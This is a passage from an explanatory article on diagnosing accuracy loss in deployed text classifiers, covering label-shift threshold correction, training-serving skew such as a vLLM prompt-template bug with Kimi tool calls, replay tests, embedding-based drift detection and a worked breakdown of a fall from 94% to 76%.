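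González and colleagues also changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing them in just one product category. Like a rise in abuse of one target group, this changes both the size of a class and the mix of texts within it. The corrected estimates were less accurate than under pure label shift. Simple counting became more accurate, but only because two of its errors partly cancelled out. A company should therefore label at least a small random sample before it trusts such an estimate.

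### Correcting the threshold

Once the company knows the new proportions, it can correct the classifier's probabilities without retraining, provided that label shift holds and that the probabilities were accurate on the old data. The calculation uses odds, meaning a probability divided by one minus that probability. If p is the old share of hateful texts and q is the new one, then

new odds = old odds × [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)]

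Suppose half the training texts were hateful and 0.7% of the new ones are. If the detector gives a tweet a 94% probability of being hateful, the odds are 15.7 to 1. Multiplying them by 0.007 / 0.993 gives corrected odds of 0.11, or a probability of about 10%. The corrected probability exceeds 50% only if the original exceeds 99.3%. The company can therefore keep the same detector and raise its threshold from 50% to 99.3%.

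If the detector's scores (as log odds) follow bell curves of equal width for the two classes, the new threshold raises precision from 10% to 81%, lowers recall from 94% to 48%, and raises F1 from 0.18 to 0.60. So part of the low F1 on the random tweets came from using a threshold suited to balanced data.

A threshold of 50% on the corrected probability gives the fewest mistakes overall, but a platform may consider a missed hateful tweet worse than a false alarm. If it considers it ten times as bad, it should flag every tweet with a corrected probability above 1/11, or 9%, which in this example means an original probability above 93%. With the same bell curves, the detector would then find 76% of hateful tweets, and about six in ten flagged tweets would be false alarms. That may be acceptable if moderators check each flagged tweet before removing it, but not if software removes them automatically.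 Tonneau and colleagues likewise conclude that public models are unsuited to fully automatic moderation and that catching most hate speech would take a lot of human review.

Changing the threshold does not change the ranking of the tweets, so average precision and AUC stay the same, and any offensive tweet that ranked above a hateful one still does. To fix the ranking, the company needs new labelled examples, especially of offensive tweets that are not hateful and of abuse aimed at groups that its training data covers poorly.

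## When the deployed software gives the model different input

Before a company pays for new labels, it should check that the model still receives text in the same form as in training. Training-serving skew is a difference between how software processes text in training and in deployment. It can change the numbers the model receives even when customers write exactly as before.

Some writers, such as Zinkevich in *Rules of Machine Learning*, a guide to practices at Google, use the term more broadly for any difference in performance between training and use, including one caused by a change in the data. The narrower meaning, which Google elsewhere calls "feature skew", is more useful in diagnosis because engineers can fix a processing fault without labelling any data.

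Such faults arise easily because training and serving run in different environments, which different people usually build, as Almeida explains in an article for the bank Nubank. Ready-made software can add another difference. For example, the serving code in PyTorch's *Source code for ts.torch_handler.text_classifier* has its own preprocessing step, which by default looks up pairs of words as well as single words. That default suits only a model that was also trained on pairs.

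### How one message becomes two inputs

Suppose the telephone company's training software converts each message to lower case and then replaces every word with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A developer rewrites the server and forgets the first step. Here is what happens to the message "SIM card NOT working":

| | In training | On the server |
|---|---|---|
| Text after preparation | sim card not working | SIM card NOT working |
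| Numbers the model receives | 412, 87, 15, 950 | 0, 87, 0, 950 |

The number 0 stands for any word outside the vocabulary. The server's version is missing both the product and the word "not", so little in the model's input indicates "fault". A message typed entirely in lower case would give the same numbers in both columns.

Most models accept a limited number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software truncates longer messages. Suppose the limit was 256 tokens in training but is 64 on the server. A customer spends 80 words describing a broken router and ends with "so please cancel my contract". The model would have received the whole email in training, but on the server it receives only the part about the router and labels the email "fault". Short chat messages are unaffected, so the errors are concentrated in long emails.

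The difference can be as small as a line break. In a real example from hamel.dev's *Tokenization Gotchas*, the training software turned a short text into tokens 6504, 13 and 32001, but the server dropped the line break, token 13, and produced only 6504 and 32001. Li, Liu and colleagues at Netflix had a similar problem after building directly on low-level tokenisation libraries. They describe the resulting mismatch as silent and costly in a passage quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Training-serving tokenizer skew*.

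Other faults leave their own patterns of errors:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Where to look for errors |
|---|---|---|
| HTML left in | Formatting tags appear among the words | Emails and web forms, but not chat |
| Missing subject line | The model receives only the body | Emails with the request in the subject |
| Swapped label order | The software gives the model's answer the wrong name | Two or more classes that exchange places |
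| Old model file | The server loads an earlier version | Topics or classes added since that version |

A swapped label order belongs with these problems because the text and the model are both fine, although the model's input does not change. Suppose the model produces four scores in the order billing, fault, cancellation, other, but the server lists the label names alphabetically. The server then records every correctly recognised cancellation as a fault, and every correctly recognised fault as a cancellation. Recall on those two classes falls almost to zero, while recall on "billing" and "other" stays the same.

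### Kimi's missing tool calls

A well-documented text case concerns a language model instead of a classifier, but the same faults can affect any classifier that works through prompts. Kimi K2 is a model from the company Moonshot AI that other people can run on their own servers, often with an open-source program called vLLM. When Kimi needs information, it can make a tool call, a structured instruction to run another program such as a search engine. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes sending a benchmark of about 4,000 requests to a vLLM server and comparing the results with those of Moonshot's own service:

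| | Moonshot's service | vLLM server, before fixes | vLLM server, after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls attempted | 1,286 | 248 | 1,325 |
| Valid tool calls | 1,286 | 218 | 1,007 |

The requests were the same, so they could not explain the loss of over 1,000 valid calls. The developer then built the complete prompts outside the server's usual process and sent them directly to the model. Most of the failures disappeared, which meant the model worked and the server was building prompts incorrectly.

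The main fault was that Kimi's prompts were missing the final marker that signals the start of the model's reply. A setting controls this marker, but the code for Kimi's prompt template, which combines the conversation into one text, accepted the setting without declaring it by name. As a security measure, vLLM passes on only declared settings, so it discarded this one without an error message. The prompt therefore ended after the user's message, and Kimi often continued the conversation in plain text instead of making a tool call.

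A second fault affected conversations with earlier tool calls. When a message was empty, vLLM converted the empty text into a list. The template was not written to handle lists, so it printed the list's code into the prompt, including the brackets and quotation marks.

The third fault was in how the server read Kimi's replies. It expected names such as "functions.search:2" and threw away otherwise valid calls named "search:2". Kimi tended to write the short form when earlier messages in the conversation contained it. Moonshot's service avoided this by rewriting the names in those messages before the model received them.

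After the Kimi team corrected the template, valid calls rose from 218 to 1,007 (the article's text gives 971), mostly because the input was now correct. Over 300 calls were still invalid, and the developer found that the model sometimes called tools not offered in the request. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component that restricts what the model can write, but vLLM had no such component. Moonshot's perfect score therefore measured the model together with its surrounding software.

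This kind of fault might look like a change in traffic. If the telephone company's prompts lost the final instruction to name a category, the model might continue the customer's complaint instead of classifying it. The software might then record "other" because it found no category in the reply, and a manager would see what looked like a sudden rise in unusual messages.

According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, uses a program instead of a text template to build the token sequence directly, and vLLM has versions of that program in two programming languages. Engineers still have to check that both versions produce the same tokens.

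### Missing data in Google's app store

The best-known case of training-serving skew involves recommendations in the Google Play app store rather than text. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017) describes how engineers compared training data with the live system's logs from the same day and found that a few of the model's inputs were always present in training but always missing from the logs. Fixing this raised the app installation rate from the store's main page by 2% in an experiment on live users.

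Comparing data from the same day matters, because otherwise a difference could come from a change in what people were looking for. The telephone company could check its subject lines the same way. If 90% of one day's emails have a subject in the mail archive and none do in the classifier's logs, the software is losing the subjects. This comparison takes little effort, but it finds only faults that change a statistic someone has chosen to calculate.

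### How common software causes are

The review of 96 failures at Google mentioned earlier is the main evidence that software causes are common. Papasian and Underwood (2020) say in *How ML Breaks* that most of the outages had more to do with running a system across many machines than with machine learning. McGlohon (2021) reports in *Demystifying ML in Production* that 30% were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems. The count of 60 failures with no direct link to machine learning implies that 38% had one, so machine learning's exact share depends on how people classify the causes.

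These figures cover outages in one very large system that retrained its models continuously, so they do not give the probability that a software fault explains a fall in accuracy. Some outages stop a system without making any answer wrong, and a silent processing fault may never be recorded as an outage. *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* gives a more relevant figure, but the evidence for it is much weaker. It quotes an estimate by the chief technology officer of a monitoring company that human errors cause 80% of the drifts the company's service detects.

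The interviews in *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* cover a wider range of companies. In the 36 interviews analysed, five practitioners described disappointment with how models performed after deployment. One had built a simulation to test a model but overlooked that data would arrive late in real use, so the model had to predict further ahead than planned. Three others linked poor predictions to badly designed data pipelines. Several had trouble with software libraries that upgraded themselves or differed between development and production.

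In a follow-up survey, 21 practitioners rated how often they encountered each of 18 problems. Fragile pipelines, library management and data drift were all among the more frequent ones. The survey therefore supports checking for both software problems and drift, but it does not show which is more common in text classifiers.

### The replay test

The replay test checks for software faults directly. Before launch, the company runs its frozen test set through the model in the training environment and stores every answer. Later it sends the same texts through the live system and compares the new answers with the stored ones. Zinkevich says that the same example should give exactly the same result in both places and that a discrepancy probably means an engineering error. As in the tests of hosted models, a change in how customers write can't cause a discrepancy, because the texts are the same.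 Labelling drift can't cause one either, because the test compares only the model's answers.

Very small differences in the scores may be harmless. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes tiny numerical differences between training and serving software running the same model. These could change an answer when two classes are almost tied, so the company should measure this noise first, as it would for a hosted model. If the classifier does run on a hosted model, the provider may also have changed the model.

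Here too, totals can be similar even when many individual answers have changed. After the fixes, the vLLM server attempted about as many tool calls as Moonshot's service. But when the developer checked whether it made calls at the right time, its precision was only 82% and its recall 85%.

Suppose the telephone company replays 1,000 frozen messages:

| Length | Messages | Changed answers | Accuracy, stored | Accuracy, live |
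|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 64 tokens | 800 | 0 | 86% | 86% |
| Over 64 tokens | 200 | 70 | 81% | 54.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 70 | 85% | 79.7% |

Every change is in a long message, which suggests truncation. The fault lowers accuracy by 5.3 points on the frozen set, but its effect in production depends on the current share of long messages. If that share is now 30%, the same 26.5-point drop in accuracy on long messages lowers overall accuracy by about eight points.

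Storing the intermediate steps makes the fault easier to find. The company can compare them in order and stop at the first difference:

| First difference | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Prepared text | Lower-casing, leftover HTML or a missing field |
| Tokens | Tokeniser, prompt template or truncation |
| Scores | Wrong model file |
| Final label only | Label order or threshold |

To prevent such faults, Zinkevich recommends using the same code for training and serving where possible. Baylor and colleagues describe a system that saves the processing steps as part of the model, so the server cannot apply different ones.

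### Faults that replay misses

Replay tests only the software that the frozen texts pass through. If a mail program removes subject lines before messages reach the classifier's server, texts sent straight to the server will keep theirs and be classified correctly, so replay will miss the fault. To catch it, the company can send test emails from an ordinary account and compare what it wrote with what the model received. It should mark these messages and delete them afterwards. *Quality Issues in Machine Learning Software Systems* cites practitioners who said that leftover test data can end up in production data and make a model worse.

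The frozen texts must also be in their original form. If the company converted them to lower case before storing them, replay cannot detect that the server has stopped making that conversion. Replay also cannot detect a fault that damages text equally in training and on the server, although such a fault may have lowered accuracy from the start.

The frozen set may miss a new fault because its messages are old. For example, a phone update might encode emojis in a way that no message in the set does. To catch such faults, the company can take a random sample of recent messages from their original source, process them with the training software and compare the results with what the live model received. Zinkevich recommends logging the model's actual input for at least a small fraction of traffic, which makes this comparison possible.

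Some faults appear only intermittently because they affect only some servers. If one of ten servers has an old model file that changes 10% of answers, only about 1% of replayed answers will change on average, so the company should send the frozen set to each server separately. If the classifier also uses other data, such as the customer's contract type, the company needs to save a copy of that data for each message. One practitioner could not always reproduce errors in a recommendation system because the system replaced some of its input data every day.

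Developers can also use the classifier's errors to look for the fault. In a demonstration, Evidently AI, a company that makes monitoring tools, imitates data faults in drug reviews and measures how they affect a classifier's accuracy. The telephone company could remove the subject lines from its frozen emails and see whether the resulting mistakes resemble those in production. A resemblance would suggest where to look, but it would not prove that the live system had the same fault.

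### A sudden fall after a release

The date when accuracy fell can also help identify the cause. If accuracy stays near 85% for months and drops to 77% on the day of a software release, the release is the first thing to check. The company should also look for changes it did not make, such as an automatic library upgrade. The date when someone noticed the problem is less useful because the problem may have started earlier. *ML Outage Fable* (Underwood, 2021) notes that many incidents are first detected in public.

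But an outside event can cause an equally sudden fall in accuracy. A competitor may change its prices, or a celebrity may mention a product and bring in many new customers. The two causes can also coincide, for example if the telephone company launches its payment card and a new version of its app on the same morning.

A software fault can also lower accuracy gradually, for example when customers install a faulty app update over several weeks. Zinkevich describes a similar slow decline when a table of data stops updating without anyone noticing. One such table at Google Play was six months out of date, and refreshing it raised the installation rate by 2%.

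The company can check whether a release or an outside event caused the loss by running the old and new versions of its software on the same labelled messages, collected after accuracy fell. Both versions should start from the original text. If the old version scores 85% and the new one 77%, the release caused the loss. If both score 77%, the cause is probably in the messages, the labels or some part of the system that both versions share.

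## What unlabelled production text can and cannot show

Comparing two software versions in this way requires labelled messages, and most production text has no labels. The telephone company might receive a million messages a month and label 500 of them. Software can compare the rest with older text, and some methods estimate accuracy without labels. Each method relies on an assumption that the company can check only by labelling some messages.

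### Telling old text from new with a domain classifier

A domain classifier is a second model that developers train to tell old text from new. It needs no annotators, because the date of each text supplies the answer. The telephone company could build one in five steps:

1. Draw 1,000 old messages from the held-out set and 1,000 recent ones at random, and prepare both with the same software.
2. Remove dates, ticket numbers and anything else that gives away the period.
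3. Train a classifier on half of the messages to answer "old" or "new".
4. Calculate its AUC on the other half.
5. List the words that most strongly indicate "new", and read the messages with the highest scores.

An AUC near 0.5 means that the classifier separates the two periods little better than chance. Evidently AI's *Monitoring data drift on raw text data* recommends using the AUC as the measure of drift in large datasets, and comparing it with a random classifier's AUC when there are fewer than 1,000 texts. With 500 old and 500 new messages in the test half, random scores would give an AUC between about 0.46 and 0.54 95% of the time.

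The AUC is a poor guide to how much harm a change does. Suppose a tenth of the new messages are about smart watches, the domain classifier identifies all of them as new, and the rest are like the old ones. The AUC is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, barely outside the range of chance. But if the company's main classifier misclassified every watch message, its accuracy would fall from 85% to 76.5%. If instead a phone update added "Sent from my phone" to every new message, the AUC would be 1, although the extra line might not affect the main classifier's accuracy.

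The method also works only if the domain classifier can detect the differences that matter. A classifier that only counts words will miss a change in word order. A low AUC may therefore mean that the text is the same, or that the classifier was too simple or had too few examples.

### Testing whether embeddings have changed

Another approach is to turn every text into an embedding and compare the two sets of embeddings with a statistical test. According to the documentation of Alibi Detect, a software library for such tests, this is not strictly a test of P(x). An embedding keeps some properties of a text and loses others, so the choice of embedding affects which changes the test can find.

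The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares one dimension of the embedding at a time. For every value, it calculates the shares of old and new texts that fall below it. The KS statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. If 40% of old texts and 55% of new ones are below 0.2, and no other value gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.15. The test converts the statistic into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions and some will differ by chance, so a common correction multiplies each p-value by the number of dimensions.

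Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses all the dimensions together. It starts from a measure of how similar two embeddings are, and its square is

average similarity of two old texts + average similarity of two new texts − 2 × average similarity of an old and a new text

If these averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12. To find out whether chance could produce a result that large, the software shuffles the "old" and "new" marks many times and recalculates. If five of 1,000 shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is about 0.005. With enough texts, even a trivial difference gives a small p-value, so a small p-value does not mean the change is large.

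Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*, tried both tests on news articles. Their reference set was 15,000 articles about world news, business and technology. They compared it with sets of 5,000 articles in which the share of sports articles ranged from zero to 100%, using five sets at each level. These are the average p-values without sports and with 10% sports:

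| Embedding | KS, no sports | KS, 10% sports | MMD, no sports | MMD, 10% sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts, reduced to fewer dimensions | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

Every combination detected the sports articles, so the useful comparison is between the columns without them. The p-values in those columns should have been high, but MMD with word counts raised a false alarm, possibly because the word-count and Doc2Vec methods, unlike BERT, learned their embeddings from the reference articles. This may make those articles look different from any others. Using old held-out texts as the reference, instead of training texts, would avoid this problem.

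Sodar and Sekseria favour the KS test, but Feldhans and colleagues (2021), in *Drift Detection in Text Data with Document Embeddings*, found that tests comparing all embedding dimensions together, including a kernel test like MMD, did better than KS. They also found that detectors worked better on embeddings with fewer dimensions. The sports experiment does not contradict these findings, because its shift was so easy to detect that it could not show which test is better at detecting subtle changes.

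### Clusters and single texts

A statistical test gives little idea of what has changed. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) group the old embeddings into clusters and assign each new text to the nearest cluster. They then compare the old and new shares using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the shares are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, 1 when no cluster contains both old and new texts. Suppose the telephone company's old messages fall into three clusters with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the new ones have shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. The divergence is 0.04. The third cluster's share has doubled, so the company would start by reading messages from it.

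Gupta and colleagues tested this with six kinds of embedding on newsgroup posts, online comments and food reviews. For the posts and comments, they created drift by changing how many texts came from particular categories. Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method based on single words, were consistently insensitive to the changes. BERT and weighted word counts worked well in some cases and badly in others. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two embedding models from OpenAI did well on all three collections, though none was always best. Using more than about ten clusters brought little improvement. The study measured how strongly each embedding responded to changes in the text, not whether any classifier lost accuracy.

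Other detectors judge each text separately. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2023) tested whether detectors built from reviews of insurance companies could tell new insurance reviews from other texts. When the other texts were film reviews, a method based on sentence embeddings was right 99% of the time, one based on Word2Vec 58%, and one based on BERT 50%, which is no better than guessing. The BERT method scored 96% when the other texts were news articles, so a detector that works on one kind of new text can miss another.

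*Unsupervised Concept Drift Detection from Deep Learning Representations in Real-time* (Greco, Vacchetti and colleagues, 2024) presents DriftLens, a method that compares embeddings separately for each label the classifier predicts, to show which predictions the change affects most. DriftLens sets its alarm threshold by measuring how much embeddings vary across many random batches of old data when nothing has changed. It detected drift better than earlier methods in 11 of 13 tests on text, images and speech. Despite using the term "concept drift" in the title, Greco and colleagues acknowledge that without labels they can consider only changes in P(x).

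### Estimating accuracy from confidence

None of these methods estimates accuracy. The simplest way to do that without new labels is to use the classifier's own confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. The company first measures how often the classifier was right at each level of confidence on old labelled messages. It then counts how many new messages fall at each level:

| Confidence | Correct on old messages | Old messages | New messages |
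|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 600 | 400 |
| Medium | 80% | 300 | 300 |
| Low | 55% | 100 | 300 |
| Estimated accuracy | | 86.5% | 78.5% |

The estimate assumes that the classifier is still right as often as before at each confidence level, which may not be true for new topics. If 200 of the 400 high-confidence messages are about a new product and the classifier gets half of them wrong, true accuracy is 69.5%, but the estimate stays at 78.5%.

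Label shift can also break calibration. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines a completely calibrated classifier as one whose predicted probability for every class equals the true probability given the text. Even such a classifier is calibrated only for the old class proportions. In the earlier example, after cancellations became more common, an unchanged classifier would still give "please stop" a 34% probability of being a cancellation, although the true probability was 71%.

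Confidence can rise when a model gets worse. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied models trained on a company's sales records from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Each model gave a set of possible answers meant to include the right one about 90% of the time. For three of the eight tasks, the share of sets containing the right answer fell by more than 70 percentage points during the pandemic, while the models' probabilities became more concentrated on a few answers. This share is different from accuracy, but anyone who monitored only confidence would have thought the models were improving.

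### Reweighting old labels

A domain classifier can also help estimate accuracy. If it was trained on equal numbers of old and new texts and gives a text a probability p of being new, then p / (1 − p) estimates how many times as common such texts have become. A text with a probability of two-thirds gets a weight of 2. The company weights its old labelled messages this way and recalculates accuracy.

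For example, the telephone company's classifier was right on 86% of short messages and 81% of long ones. If the share of long messages rises from 20% to 30%, the reweighted accuracy falls from 85% to 84.5%. That estimate is correct if nothing else has changed. But if the server also starts truncating long messages, as in the replay example, true accuracy is about 77%. The reweighted estimate doesn't include this drop because it uses accuracy figures measured before the truncation began.

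*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods commonly assume that P(y|x) has not changed. Label shift breaks that assumption, so it requires estimating the class proportions instead.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose a compromise called SEES, which allows the class proportions and a few input features to change together. SEES reweights the old labelled data to resemble the new inputs, using weights that depend only on the label and those few features, and then calculates the weighted accuracy on the old labels. It assumes that, among cases with the same label and the same values of the changed features, the remaining features are distributed as before. The remaining features must also differ enough between those groups for only one set of weights to fit.

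In one test, a model predicted whether people had COVID-19. In the old data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. The researchers then drew new data in which 50% of the younger and 80% of the older people did. The model's accuracy on the two datasets differed by 15.5 points:

| Method | What may change | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|
| SEES | Class proportions and a few features | 16.7 points |
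| Label-shift method | Class proportions | 26.3 points |
| Covariate-shift method | Mix of inputs | 1.6 points |

This test favours SEES because the researchers created exactly the kind of change it assumes. On three datasets with real differences between states or years, the better version of SEES had a typical error of 1.7 to 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 to 5.2 for the label-shift method and 3.4 to 5.2 for the covariate-shift method.

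All the datasets were tables with columns such as age and location. SEES would be harder to apply to text because a new topic can change most dimensions of an embedding at once. A company could describe its messages with a few simple features, such as channel, length and product, but the remaining features would still have to satisfy the assumption.

### Why tests of the input can miss a change in the labels

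If the inputs stay the same and only the correct labels change, no test of the inputs can detect it. The proof is short. Take any test that uses the old labelled data, the classifier and a set of new texts without labels. Consider two situations:

1. The new texts come from the old distribution P(x), and the old labelling rule still applies.
2. The new texts come from the same P(x), but a different labelling rule applies.

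In both situations, the test receives the same old data and the same classifier, and any given set of new texts is equally likely to occur. The result depends only on these inputs and any random shuffling, which does not depend on the labels. Each possible result therefore has the same probability in both situations, and the same texts and shuffles give the same result.

Accuracy can still be completely different. In the second situation, the classifier might be wrong about every text, and accuracy would be zero. An estimate that is right in the first situation must then be wrong in the second. Embeddings, predictions and confidence scores do not help, because they all come from the texts. Chen and colleagues use this argument to explain why their method needs an assumption about what can change.

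*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a less extreme case. The inputs stay the same, but each label has a probability β of being replaced by a random wrong one. For the telephone company's four classes, an initial accuracy of 85% and β = 0.2, measured accuracy would be

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 / 3 = 69%

Every test of the inputs would behave as if nothing had happened.

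A change in the labels often comes with a change in the texts. When the telephone company launches its payment card, customers also begin to mention shops and refunds. A domain classifier would probably detect those words, but it would not show that the correct label for "my card isn't working" had changed.

### Shifts that do little harm

Conversely, a detected shift does not always mean that a classifier has lost accuracy. In *Temporal Adaptation of BERT and Performance on Downstream Document Classification*, Röttger and Pierrehumbert (2021) gave BERT extra training on a million unlabelled Reddit comments about news. Its perplexity on political comments, a measure of how badly it predicts hidden words, fell by 57%, from 19.5 to 8.4. They then trained both the original and the further-trained model to identify which of five political forums a comment came from. The extra training raised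 macro F1 only from 43.2 to 43.8 when they used 20,000 labelled comments, and from 36.0 to 39.1 when they used 2,000.

This evidence is indirect, because the researchers changed the model and kept the test comments the same, and the large improvement in fit came from learning Reddit's language in general. But it shows that a model's fit to a text can change greatly with little effect on its performance on a classification task.

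Their results on time help explain why. Extra training on news comments from the same month as the test comments improved word prediction by a further 1%, but did not clearly improve classification. Much of the improvement in word prediction came from names in the news, such as Brett Kavanaugh, whom the US Senate confirmed to the Supreme Court in October 2018. His name appeared in all five forums, so it did little to distinguish them, but a drift detector could easily have flagged it. Labelled comments from the test month did raise macro F1, from 43.2 to 45.4, so the language had also changed in ways that affected classification.

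Lee's sales records allow a more direct comparison because three of the tasks used the same seven columns of data, one to predict an order's plant, one its shipping point and one its delivery terms. The average KS statistic was therefore 0.86 for all three. The changes in accuracy were −8.7, +13.1 and +63.4 points. Lee labels these figures "Acc Drop" but defines them as later accuracy minus earlier accuracy and describes positive values as improvements, so they are probably one loss and two gains. Either way, accuracy rose on some tasks and fell on others under the same shift in inputs.

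MMD, a domain classifier and a third measure of drift detected a shift in all eight tasks. The domain classifier distinguished old records from new ones more than 99.9% of the time. Yet the share of answer sets that included the right answer fell by between 0.1 and 77 percentage points, and none of the three measures had a rank correlation above 0.19 with the size of that fall. Eight tasks are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but the measures clearly did not separate harmless shifts from serious ones.

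### Choosing which texts to label

These methods are most useful for deciding which texts to label. Gupta and colleagues monitored search queries on a design website for two and a half months. Drift rose in the fifth week, mostly because of one cluster of queries that were gibberish or not in English. People then investigated and found that engineers had changed how the data pipeline handled such queries. They could use the cluster to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the users or the software had changed.

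Suppose the telephone company can label 500 messages, and its domain classifier picks out an unusual group that makes up 10% of traffic. A random sample would contain only about 50 messages from the group, so the estimated accuracy for the group would have a standard error of about seven points. If the company instead labels 200 random messages from the group and 300 from the rest, that error falls to about 3.5 points. To estimate overall accuracy, it then has to weight the results by each group's share of traffic. If accuracy is 52% in the unusual group and 84% in the rest, overall accuracy is 0.1 × 52 + 0.9 × 84 = 80.8%. Averaging the 500 results without weights would give 71.2%, almost ten points too low.

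The low accuracy in the unusual group could come from a new topic, a changed labelling rule or a software fault, so the company still needs the replay and relabelling tests. It also needs the 300 labels from messages that look ordinary, because the correct labels for those messages may have changed, and tests of the text alone can't detect that.

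## A worked diagnosis of a fall from 94% to 76%

Several causes can lower accuracy at once, so a company often has to run several tests and divide the loss among the causes they reveal. The following case and its numbers are invented. The telephone company trained a classifier that scored 94% on its 9,000 training messages and 91% on 1,000 held-out messages. Over the next year, the company started selling smart watches, rewrote its server software and hired new annotators.

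The company now draws 500 random messages from live traffic. It shuffles them with the 1,000 old held-out messages, hides the dates and has its current annotators label all 1,500. The classifier is right on 76% of the recent messages, 18 points below its training score.

### Checking that the fall is not chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy measured on n independent examples:

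standard error = √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

The standard error for 76% on 500 messages is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 500), or 1.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which is 3.7 points, so production accuracy is probably between 72.3% and 79.7%. The held-out score has a standard error of 0.9 points. The two samples are independent, so the difference in accuracy has a standard error of √(1.9² + 0.9²), or 2.1 points. The fall from 91% to 76% is 15 points, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 19, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

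The formula assumes that each message is drawn independently. Suppose the company had instead sampled 100 whole conversations of five messages each. A classifier that misreads one message in a conversation is likely to misread others, so the 500 messages would contain less information than 500 drawn independently. If errors within a conversation had a correlation of 0.3, the interval would widen from 3.7 points either way to about 5.5. Miller found a larger effect on a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, where accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

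The interval is also unreliable for small groups. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The problem is worse for smaller samples and for scores near 0 or 100%. If 25 of the 500 messages are cancellations and the classifier finds 24, the usual formula gives an interval for recall of 88% to 104%, even though recall cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, is 80% to 99%.

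A company that monitors accuracy every month also needs a rule for smaller falls. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (Wang, 2026) proposes one for models that predict whether borrowers will repay. The bank sets a threshold for a serious loss in advance and looks for causes only if the whole interval lies beyond it. If the interval excludes zero but includes the threshold, the bank monitors the model more often. With a threshold of five points, the telephone company's loss is clearly large enough to investigate.

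### One change at a time

The company now alters the old test set to match production conditions, one change at a time, and measures accuracy after each change. It has already checked the held-out messages for duplicates and for customers who also appear in the training set, so 91% is a fair starting point.

It first sends the held-out messages through the live system, as in the replay test, and accuracy falls to 89%. It then scores the same answers against the current annotators' labels instead of the original ones, as in the blind relabelling test, and gets 86%. The software and the annotators are now the same for old and recent messages, so only the messages differ.

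Finally, the company separates the recent messages by topic. Three-quarters concern topics that the training data covered, and the classifier is right on 84% of them. The other quarter concern smart watches, and it is right on 52% of those. The weighted average is 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 52% = 76%.

| Messages and conditions | Accuracy | Fall in points | 95% interval for the fall | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
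| Training messages | 94% | | | |
| Held-out messages | 91% | 3 | 1.2 to 4.8 | Overfitting |
| Held-out messages, live system | 89% | 2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Software fault |
| Held-out messages, live system, current labels | 86% | 3 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Labelling drift |
| Recent messages on known topics | 84% | 2 | −2.3 to 6.3 | Possibly chance |
| All recent messages | 76% | 8 | 5.3 to 10.7 | New topic |

The two-point fall on known topics could be due to chance, because its confidence interval includes zero. Miller recommends calculating in advance how many examples a comparison needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 86% to 84%, the company would need about 5,000 labelled messages from each period.

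The fall from the software fault is also two points, but the evidence for it is much stronger because both scores come from the same messages. The live system got 28 messages wrong that the classifier had got right before, and 8 right that it had got wrong. For two runs on the same n messages,

standard error = √(changes − net change² / n) / n

where "changes" counts the answers that went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Here that is √(36 − 20² / 1,000) / 1,000, or 0.6 points, compared with 1.3 points for two separate samples. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing the results and averaging repeated answers can reveal differences several times smaller between language models.

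The labelling result still needs the usual checks of the blind relabelling test, which rule out ordinary disagreement and concept shift.

The company should sort the messages by topic before anyone looks at the classifier's errors. If it used the errors to choose which messages to group together, it would find a quarter of the messages with low accuracy in any sample.

### Why software and labels come first

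Replay is worth doing first because it takes little effort, needs no new labels, and checks for software faults, which can spoil later measurements. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* describes a simulation with a classifier that predicts which customers will leave. When the researchers increased the share of less active customers, reweighting the old labelled data predicted the new F1 accurately. When they instead set the activity figures to zero for a random half of the customers, as a failed database join might, the prediction error was much larger because reweighting treated the zeros as a real change in the customers.

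The next step is to check the labels, because a change in the labelling rule affects every comparison between old and recent messages. If the company had compared accuracy on the recent messages directly with the original held-out score, it would have seen a seven-point fall on known topics, from 91% to 84%. Five of those points come from the software and the labels.

Wang uses a similar sequence for credit models. After ruling out chance, the bank removes the effect of products it has added or dropped, adjusts for changes in the shares of the remaining products, and then reweights the old data to match the new borrowers. Wang treats any remaining loss as a sign that the model has become outdated. But the sequence has no separate step for software faults, so a fault could be mistaken for a change in the borrowers or an outdated model. A company that adapts this sequence should put replay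 near the beginning.

### The formal version

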